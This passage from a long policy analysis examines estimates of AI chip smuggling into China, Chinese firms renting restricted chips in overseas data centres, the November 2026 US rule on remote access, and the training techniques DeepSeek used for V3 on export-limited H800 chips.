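In the worst case, all 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips would be among the 80,000 or so that Epoch attributes to Super Micro. The alleged total would then fall by 39%, from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. Epoch had already discounted Megaspeed by about half, so the diversion median would fall by less, about 29%, to 375,000, using the midpoints from the earlier example. The resale route does not depend on Megaspeed or Super Micro, so with a 60% weight on diversion, the combined median would be about 560,000. If half of the Megaspeed chips overlapped,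 the combined median would be about 610,000.

The indictment could also raise the estimate. Epoch discounted Megaspeed more heavily than Super Micro because the evidence against Megaspeed came from journalists. If prosecutors' support justified treating the two alike, the combined median would rise to about 710,000, assuming that between half and all of the chips reached China and that there was no overlap. This change would be premature, because prosecutors have not said how many chips went to China in the Megaspeed case, or that the 50,000 missing chips went there.

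The link more seriously weakens the estimate of the detection rate. Two unrelated discoveries of this size would suggest that investigators were finding large schemes fairly regularly. If both belong to one network, they are closer to a single discovery, which is poor evidence of how many other schemes remain hidden.

### Do other estimates confirm it?

Two other public estimates are of similar size. Grunewald and Fist, writing for CNAS, estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The table uses Epoch's conversion of that figure into H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, estimates 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together.

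| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | Not given | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
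| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch used CNAS's seller numbers and volumes for its resale route. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch used the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times report. (Epoch dates ChinaTalk's estimate to April 2025, but the article uses the indictment, so it must be from 2026.) Only Epoch's list of diversions adds a substantially different method.

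The estimates differ largely because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that the number of chips grew by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025 but that their computing power tripled, because it assumes about half of the 2025 chips were from the Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk assumes fewer Blackwells. It also counts each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as a full H100e, although CNAS assumed about a third were A100s. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

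A single case can change these estimates considerably. In ChinaTalk's article, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro news led him to raise his lower bound on smuggling. His range for the two years combined is probably too wide, because he added the two low ends together and the two high ends together. Unless the errors in the two years are closely linked, the true figures are unlikely to be near the low end in both years or near the high end in both.

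Grunewald and Fist also modelled cloud companies in South and South-East Asia that would order chips openly and send some of them to China. They assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40–99% of them. The middle values give about 70,000 chips a year. But because the press had written mostly about small sellers, they put the chance that smugglers used this method in 2024 at about 20%. The two cases that most resemble it, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 130,000 allegedly smuggled chips in two years, or 65,000 a year. If the allegations are true, Grunewald and Fist estimated the scale of the method well but underestimated the chance that it was being used.

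### The forecasts of 2023

Grunewald co-wrote two forecasts of the trade in 2023, before it became large. In *AI chip smuggling into China* (2023), Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to bring in only hundreds of restricted chips that year. Their median forecast for 2025 was 5,500 chips, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000 and about a 20% chance of more than 25,000. This assumed that people linked to China would aim for large-scale smuggling and that nobody would introduce new countermeasures. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published later the same month, Fist and Grunewald predicted that a concerted effort would bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year.

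The forecast for 2023 fits what the policy analyst Gregory Allen later told a House committee. He said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him of large H100 operations by early 2024. The Earthmade case may change this timeline, because the alleged purchases began in 2023.

The forecast for 2025 was much too low if the later estimates are roughly right. Epoch's median of 280,000 chips is about 50 times the forecast and lies outside its 95% range. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China in three weeks of 2025. At Epoch's average price, those servers would contain about 16,000 chips, three times the forecast for the whole year. The admitted facts alone do not contradict the forecast, because the 1,776 Hao Global chips are well below it.

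Grunewald and Aird identified the two main smuggling methods, shell companies buying small quantities and cloud companies ordering in bulk, and correctly expected bulk orders to move more chips. They then lowered their overall estimate, partly because they sensed that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks from afar. They also made their forecast two weeks before BIS restricted the A800 and H800, a change that gave Chinese buyers a much stronger reason to turn to smugglers.

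### Customs records, and the missing figure for 2026

Trade statistics offer a check that does not rely on sellers or prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis that found China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such a gap could arise if exporters hid the destination in Malaysia and importers then declared the servers in China, where the trade is generally lawful. If the unmatched $3.2 billion of servers contained the same mix of chips as the Super Micro servers, they would represent about 180,000 H100e.

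Epoch says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling. Customs records often differ for innocent reasons. Malaysia may record a server as an export to Hong Kong, for example, while China records it as an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Still, the gap covers a single country and is about 240 times the $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS (2026) found by looking for documents that named the chips. The gap makes a total of only a few tens of thousands of H100e hard to believe, but it can't be used to choose between 300,000 and a million. It also can't be added to the alleged total, because some servers may be counted in both.

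None of the three estimates goes beyond 2025. Epoch AI's later figures for China's computing power are not an independent check on them, because Epoch has included its own smuggling estimate in its chip ownership data since 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Epoch previously left smuggled chips out, explaining in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that the volumes might be significant but seemed unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies.

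Prices are the best indirect evidence for 2026. A B300 server cost five to six times as much in China as in the United States, which suggests that smugglers were bringing in far fewer than buyers wanted. The price gap does not show that they brought in fewer than in 2025, because demand for computing power was also growing. The B300 is also faster than the chips smuggled in 2024, so the number of chips could have fallen while their total computing power rose.

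## How did Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centres abroad?

Chinese companies also used restricted chips in data centres abroad, which the smuggling estimates don't count. The companies rented chips in Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere, sent their data there over the internet and copied the finished models back to China. They probably obtained at least as much computing power this way as through smuggling. Under the rules as commonly understood, these rentals were generally legal until November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for large ones.

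### Why renting was legal

US export controls apply when someone ships a chip abroad or transfers it to someone else there. A customer who rents a chip never takes possession of it and receives only the results of its calculations. According to TechSpot, the rules did not stop a non-Chinese operator in a permitted country from buying Nvidia's best chips and selling cloud access to them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese companies could even legally rent chips in data centres in the United States.

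BIS could have limited remote access as a condition of its export licences, but it generally did not. For most of the period, it required no licence to ship chips to Malaysia or Singapore, so it could not impose such a condition on those shipments.

Two limits did apply, the first of which was on owning the chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), companies headquartered in China and their foreign subsidiaries have needed a licence to receive restricted chips anywhere in the world since 17 November 2023. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance could therefore rent an H100 in Malaysia but could not buy one without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so its status became unclear when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule. Hogan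 Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

The second limit concerned military users and blacklisted companies. When BIS began reviewing exports of chips such as the H200 case by case in January 2026, it required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers so that these users could not access the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The licences also reportedly capped the number of H200s per buyer. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) points out that no cap applied to renting, even for the more powerful Blackwell chips.

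### How the arrangement works

A rented cluster often involves at least three companies. One owns the building and supplies power and cooling, a second owns the servers, and the Chinese customer rents them. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) estimates that 84% of South-East Asia's data centres rent space to others in this way. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

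Industry experts told Asia Times that Chinese firms could either buy computing power in South-East Asia or install their own server cabinets there. The second option is legally much riskier because a Chinese company that put restricted chips in its own cabinets would own them and, since 2023, would have needed a licence.

Moving the data is fairly easy. A training set of 15 trillion tokens of text, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry in about 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, and the same connection can return it to China in 13 minutes. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have put export controls on some models' parameters.

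Latency, the delay on a long connection, doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk argues that it probably does. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the customer in China only has to start the run and monitor it. Latency would matter if a company split one training run between Malaysia and China. A reader who made a similar objection in a comment on the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. If so, a company might train a model abroad on public text and do any further training on its users' conversations at home.

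A company that rents chips avoids the smuggler's mark-up and can leave repairs to an operator with access to Nvidia's support. But it can't move or resell the chips, or keep them when the contract ends, and the operator can cut off access. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, but Tan notes that they have the technical ability. American surveillance law can also require cloud companies based in the United States to hand over information about foreign customers, which may be why Chinese firms seem to prefer providers elsewhere.

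### Who rented chips, and where?

Renting grew after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. In November, the Financial Times cited people with direct knowledge who said Chinese companies had steadily moved training to data centres abroad since April, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. Alibaba and ByteDance were both using centres in South-East Asia to train their latest models.

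ByteDance is probably the largest customer. Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital helped found, opened a site for it in Malaysia in 2022. ByteDance also has a cluster with the US cloud company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the Wall Street Journal has reported on another arrangement through Aolani Cloud. In 2026 Thailand approved a TikTok infrastructure project worth $24.8 billion, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). That sum is weak evidence of restricted chip use, since TikTok also needs ordinary servers to store and deliver videos.

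In its largest known deal, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. If the contract lasts five years, that is about $1.80 per chip per hour, presumably including electricity and maintenance. A smuggled B200 server bought at 2025 prices would have cost about $1.30 per chip per hour over the same period, excluding electricity and maintenance. Renting therefore cost Tencent little or nothing extra, and it avoided the risks of smuggling.

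Smaller firms also used restricted chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries, though not all of them necessarily obtained it. Alibaba's deals with Megaspeed are the main case in which investigators suspect that a cloud company also sent chips to China.

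*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) describes the broadest survey, a New York Times analysis of investment filings, trade records and industry data. The newspaper examined 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. American banks, hedge funds and state pension funds had legally invested nearly $7.5 billion in China-linked companies that build, supply or run data centres in the region.

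The count of 29 is a minimum, but it doesn't measure how many restricted chips Chinese companies were using. A data centre could qualify because its builder has a Chinese shareholder, even if every tenant is American. Garcia Herrero instead estimates that 32% of operating capacity in the same four countries has Chinese owners or tenants, and that the share is already above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. The overall share would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese.

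### How much computing power did they rent?

Writing in ChinaTalk, Zakaria gives a median estimate of about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria assigned a range of possible sizes to each known project, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. As with smuggling, nobody has measured the undiscovered share, so the multiplier is largely a guess.

King gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e for Chinese rentals. The lower figure comes from published reports. The upper figure is roughly all the computing power that cloud companies could have rented out worldwide, excluding what American AI labs use. King thinks the true number is probably close to the lower figure if the reports are accurate. But that would mean journalists had found nearly all the rentals, which is unlikely because cloud companies do not publish their customer lists.

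By comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e. Rented chips make up about 37% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the share at 23% for 2026 and expects it could reach 32% in 2027, according to Garcia Herrero. The institute made this forecast before the new rule had any effect.

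### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send restricted chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. The same limit applies to customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The rule does not directly regulate the rental of computing power.

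The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or 95 servers with eight chips each. It is equivalent to only 333 B200s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) uses the same H100 conversion, equating 790 million TPP with about 50,000 chips. All the large arrangements with known chip counts are well above the threshold, and so is the cluster on which DeepSeek says it trained V3 in China.

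| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3: 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| INF Tech: 2,300 Blackwells, counted as B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent in Japan: 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its Chinese business among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If an operator provides 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites, each site's 4.7 million TPP is well below the threshold. But if the sites are linked, their combined 14.2 million TPP requires a licence. A Chinese company could still rent 300 chips from each of three unconnected operators and run separate jobs on them, but if it connected the chips for one training run, BIS might regard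 the sites as linked.

The rule also covers changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for Malaysian customers can need a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already provided more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters mainly to operators that want to buy more chips.

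Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. This could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose apps depend on such systems. The exemption is also difficult for operators to apply, because the same chips can run a recommendation system one day and train a language model the next.

A separate rule requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. It exempts American buyers if the exporter files the required reports, but this does not lift the limit on Chinese customers. For example, Oracle could receive chips in Johor for its own use under the exemption, but a supplier would still need a licence if it knew the chips would serve ByteDance above the threshold.

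*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This arrangement is unusual. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

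### Were the earlier deployments legal?

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable" and advises operators to assess the risk of enforcement. Six months before the rule, Tan had called such rentals "perfectly legal".

The 2023 limit on ownership is one possible source of the dispute. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS wrote that it would overlook missing licences under the AI Diffusion Rule only for chips that were "not for entities headquartered in" China and the other listed countries. If a Malaysian company bought servers to fill an order from ByteDance, an official could argue that the chips were "for" ByteDance from the start. The Malaysian company could reply that it owned the servers and sold ByteDance only a service. The official's argument would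 be stronger for a cluster built to one customer's specifications than for a cloud with hundreds of customers.

The same guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that BIS did not define the term. An operator that bought its chips openly and rented them to a Chinese company therefore can't be sure that it qualifies.

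### First effects

Chinese companies had expected restrictions. On 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, three unnamed people said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving Nvidia chips abroad and that other companies had already contacted data centres, according to The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026). Smaller AI labs were considering the same step. A contract signed that week would have offered little protection, because the 90-day deadline also applies to existing arrangements.

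After the rule came out, Nvidia told partners including Dell and Super Micro that it was temporarily suspending server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to one unnamed industry insider cited by Yicai Global. The New York Times also found that Nvidia had halted some sales to the four countries. In late November Nvidia said it would require buyers abroad to run software that tracks the location of its products. Such software could help detect smuggling, but a chip's location does not show who is renting it.

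Lenders have also become more cautious. A company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients recently asked to extend its loans, and the lenders delayed, citing due diligence. Bridge and another operator, DayOne, look especially exposed. Garcia Herrero calculates that they hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators and depend on China mainly through ByteDance. Faisal reports that the share prices of Bitdeer and several other listed operators have more than halved since late September, though that was weeks before the rule.

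Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. His statement is fairly good evidence that renting mattered, because a company president has little reason to exaggerate such a problem to shareholders. But it is a forecast, and the deadline for existing providers has not yet passed.

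### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters of restricting remote access say it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip to a customer who can still use it over the internet. A battlefield weapon needs a chip on board, but a company can train a frontier model or analyse intelligence on rented chips. Tan adds that blocking rentals would give Washington more bargaining power over chip sales, because a Chinese company that can rent a B200 has less need to buy a licensed H200.

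INF Tech's 2,300 chips have more than twice the computing power of DeepSeek's V3 cluster, although the largest training runs now need many more chips. Tan understates what they can do by writing that they were enough to adjust existing frontier models but far too few to train new ones. The argument against controls that individual rentals are too small to matter therefore fits INF Tech's case poorly, and it fits Tencent's and ByteDance's arrangements even less well.

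Enforcement is a more serious problem. A customer can hide behind a shell company in a third country, disguise its internet address or divide its work among several providers. BIS already struggles to check shipments of hardware, so the cloud companies would have to do most of the vetting, and they lose revenue whenever they reject a customer. Inspectors who count servers would find nothing wrong, because the servers would be where the operator said they were. Still, a billion-dollar contract for 15,000 chips would be much harder to disguise than a rental of a few hundred, so the rule will probably restrict the largest training clusters more effectively than smaller ones.

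The rule also appears to let Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States, because BIS describes the new limit as covering data centres overseas. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would cover rentals both in the United States and overseas by treating remote access as an export. Renting in the United States may appeal less to Chinese companies because American agencies can monitor them more easily there. Some opponents of controls consider easier monitoring an advantage of allowing rentals, though Tan leaves open how much useful intelligence the United States gets from them.

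Critics also warn that the United States will lose influence. Host governments may resent American rules about whom their data centres can serve, and operators may turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. An industry expert quoted by Yicai Global expects some operators in South-East Asia to consider Chinese chips, but says the chips still need time to mature. Chinese suppliers also have very few to export, according to Tan, so most operators can't switch soon. Companies in China could switch sooner, because those that lose access to data centres abroad will have to run more of their work on domestic chips.

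Beijing could also retaliate. When Washington extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and weapons. Both governments later suspended their measures for a year. Garcia Herrero notes that the trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, about five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. Congress may add further controls in the meantime. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to include several in the annual defence bill.

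## How were large models trained on chips with slower links?

Chinese developers also trained large models in China, on the weakened chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell them. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. Newer models have since overtaken it, but other developers have reused much of its training method. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips.

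### Why chips wait for one another

The H800's weakness was NVLink, the interconnect inside a server. Nvidia had cut it to 400 GB per second, counting both directions, so an H800 can send at most 200 GB per second. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, puts the achievable speed at about 160. Data going to another server takes a slower route through the chip's own InfiniBand network card, which carries 50 GB per second, or about 40 in practice.

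DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. During training, DeepSeek stored about 12 bytes for each one, which held the parameter itself, its latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. The total, about 8 terabytes, would fill the memory of 100 H800s, so engineers have to split the model across many chips, which then have to exchange results.

Engineers can split a model's training among chips in several ways. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different text and then combine their corrections. Tensor parallelism divides each multiplication among several chips, which merge their partial results repeatedly within every layer. This produces so much traffic that engineers generally have to run it over the fastest links in the cluster, as *LLM360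 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, explains. Those links are the NVLink connections, which Nvidia had slowed down in the H800.

DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism in training. Each chip then had to hold more of the model, so the engineers saved memory elsewhere, for example by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. With the design they chose, the chips still needed about as much time to exchange data as to do arithmetic, so a chip that did the two in turn would spend about half its time waiting.

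### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token, plus one more expert that processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

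The mixture-of-experts design makes up for having few chips, but it increases the load on the links between them. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. A token's eight experts are usually on other chips, so the cluster has to send them the token's data, which is 7,168 numbers, and collect the results. This happens in 58 of the model's 61 layers.

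Uneven demand would make the waiting worse, because a chip with a popular expert would hold up all the others. The usual remedy adds a penalty for imbalance to the model's training objective, which can make the model itself worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bonus or handicap that counts only when the router makes its choice. After every training step, the software lowered the value by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by the same amount for underused ones. (DeepSeek kept a very weak penalty as well, to prevent extreme cases within a single text.)

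### At most four servers per token

If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, its data would cross the slow InfiniBand network eight times. DeepSeek changed the router to prevent this. For each token, the router adds up the two highest expert scores in each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals and picks the eight experts from those. The data then crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink distributes it to the right chips within each server.

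By a rough estimate, the limit made communication take less time than computation, so a chip could do both at once without waiting for data. Suppose each chip handles 4,096 tokens at a time, sends 7,168 numbers per token at one byte each and gets the results back at two bytes each. One copy of the data is then 4,096 × 7,168 × 3 bytes, or 88 megabytes. At 40 GB per second, eight copies take about 18 milliseconds, and the four allowed by the limit take about 9. The forward arithmetic for one layer takes about 14 milliseconds at the average speed of the V3 run.

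The slowed NVLink was still fast enough to move data between chips within a server. At 160 GB per second, it is 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so it can pass each token to an average of 3.2 experts per server without becoming a bottleneck. DeepSeek-V3 needs only two per server, and DeepSeek calculated that the model could have used 13 experts per token instead of eight with the same communication overhead.

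The disadvantage is that a token can't always reach its best experts, because one of them may be on the fifth-best server. DeepSeek tested the restricted router on smaller models before using it, but dropped the restriction in its next generation of models, which suggests that its engineers had accepted the restriction as a compromise.

### Hiding communication behind computation

DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages. A small batch of text goes through the stages in order, and the corrections then travel back through them. In a simple pipeline, the last stage waits for the first batch to arrive, and the first stage waits for corrections to come back. Engineers call this idle time the bubble.

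DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, feeds batches in from both ends of the pipeline at once. Each stage usually has one batch going forward and another going backward, so it can compute on one while it exchanges data for the other. DeepSeek split the work on each batch into pieces (attention, sending data to the experts, the experts' computation, and collecting the results) and arranged them so that communication for one batch ran alongside computation for the other.

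The bubble also becomes shorter. With P stages, the standard schedule and DualPipe have idle times of

standard: (P − 1) × (F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1) × (FB + B − 3W)

where F is the time for a forward piece, B the time for a full backward piece, W the part of B that calculates corrections to the parameters, and FB the time for a forward and a backward piece run together. Take P = 16, F = 1, B = 2 and W = 1, and suppose that running two pieces together saves no time at all, so that FB = 3. The standard schedule then idles for 45 units and DualPipe for 14. An earlier improved schedule, ZB1P, would idle for 15, so DualPipe's advantage over it comes almost entirely from the overlap.

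DualPipe requires two copies of the parameters on the chips, but this takes little extra memory when the experts are spread over 64 chips. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step at 19.9 seconds, of which 2.1 seconds, or about 10%, were still lost to pipeline bubbles, when chips sit idle waiting for work from other chips.

### Twenty of 132 processor blocks

Moving the data also takes up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 processor blocks, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Some of them have to forward data between InfiniBand and NVLink, add up the experts' results and put the data in the right place in memory. If these jobs could interrupt any block at any time, the arithmetic would slow down unpredictably.

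DeepSeek reserved 20 blocks for communication and left the other 112 to compute. It grouped the 20 into ten channels, and software shifted capacity between sending, forwarding and receiving as the load changed. The engineers wrote parts of this code in PTX, a low-level language close to the chip's instructions. This let them control how transfers used the chip's shared cache, so that communication interfered less with computation. PTX is Nvidia's language, so the code tied DeepSeek more closely to Nvidia's hardware.

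DeepSeek reserved 15% of the chip's processor blocks for data transfers, so the specialised multiplication circuits in those blocks went unused. Its technical report recommends that chipmakers build separate hardware for these transfers.

### FP8 without too much rounding error

Most developers trained in BF16, a 16-bit format. An H800 calculates twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format that also halves the memory each number takes and the time needed to send it. Nvidia's software already supported FP8 training, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had used it before DeepSeek-V3.

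FP8 is hard to use because it can represent so few numbers. In the variant that DeepSeek chose, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. Software therefore multiplies a whole grid of numbers by a common scaling factor so that the largest just fits. A single extreme value can then erase the small ones. If the largest number in the grid is 4,480, the software has to divide everything by 10, and every number below about 0.01 rounds to zero.

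DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. For the data that passes through the model, a group is 128 consecutive numbers from one token, and for the parameters it is a 128-by-128 block. An extreme value therefore reduces precision only in its own group. In another group whose largest number is 1, the software multiplies every number by 448, so numbers as small as about two millionths are not rounded to zero.

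Adding up the products caused a second kind of error. The H800's multiplication circuits keep only about 14 bits of precision when they sum FP8 products, and a large model sums thousands at a time. In DeepSeek's test on random grids with 4,096 products per sum, the worst error was almost 2%. Its engineers fixed this by moving the running total to other circuits on the chip after every 128 products and adding the totals there at 32 bits. The same step applied the scaling factors. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, in 16 or 32 bits.

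To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16. The models had 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, according to Zhao and colleagues. The FP8 versions' training error stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 versions', which DeepSeek considers normal random variation. The larger model was about a third the size of DeepSeek-V3, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the method works at full size, though only repeating the full run in BF16 would have tested this directly.

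### What the training run cost

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the corrections. The main run therefore needed about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reports that pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. Dividing the estimated number of operations in pre-training by that chip time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly 35% of the H800's BF16 peak of 989 trillion.

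Zhao and colleagues report a higher utilisation because they include the attention calculations, which the rule of six leaves out. They give 39% or 44%, depending on how they count attention. Replacing the rule of six with their figure of 250 billion operations per token also gives 39%. All these percentages are measured against the BF16 peak. Most of the multiplications ran in FP8, where the peak is twice as high, so the chips' true utilisation was lower.

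DeepSeek's claim, which many people doubted, is physically plausible, since the calculation implies that the chips ran at 35% of their BF16 peak. If the company had reported a fifth of the chip-hours, the figure would have been 175%, which is hardly believable even with FP8. But the calculation can't rule out that the run used more chip-hours than DeepSeek reported, because a utilisation of 20% would also be plausible.

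The famous cost of $5.6 million comes from the same chip-hours:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning after the main run | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 hourly price is an assumed rental rate, and it does not look too low. Megaspeed's chips cost $34,000 each, including their share of the server, or about $1 an hour over four years before electricity and maintenance.

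The figure is misleading mainly when people treat it as the cost of developing DeepSeek-V3. The report states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries, data and the cluster itself, which would have cost about $70 million at $34,000 per chip. Nor does it include the cost of training R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek used to produce training material for V3. If DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips, as SemiAnalysis estimated, the final run used about 4% of them for two months.

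The $5.6 million is therefore comparable with what another developer spent on one final training run. It is a poor guide to what a newcomer would need to spend to reach the same point.

### Which steps answered the export rules?

The clearest response to the rules was avoiding tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues explain is inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. *K2-V2* (2025) describes training with tensor parallelism on H200s, which have full-speed NVLink. Yet developers outside China have avoided it too. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on H200s, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), and trained its successor without tensor parallelism, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The successor is a mixture of experts, like DeepSeek-V3, and that design may have influenced the choice more than link speed did.

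The limit of four servers per token mainly reduces InfiniBand traffic rather than making up for slower NVLink, and there is no sign that DeepSeek's InfiniBand was slower than anyone else's. Zhao and colleagues write that eight 400-gigabit network cards per server helped to compensate for the weaker NVLink, but the K2-V2 cluster also had eight cards of that speed per server. An American laboratory with H100s would have had the same reason to limit traffic between servers, and would have gained more from the method because its NVLink was faster.

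Reserving processor blocks for communication also now looks less like a response to the export rules. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SK Telecom kept all traffic between experts within single servers but still reserved 24 to 32 blocks for that traffic, more than DeepSeek had. Its model also used FP8 with a separate scaling factor for each group of numbers.

Mixture of experts saves arithmetic, which any laboratory would want, and it predates the export controls. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the American start-up Arcee AI with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. FP8 also appeals to laboratories everywhere, since it speeds up arithmetic and saves memory regardless of link speed.

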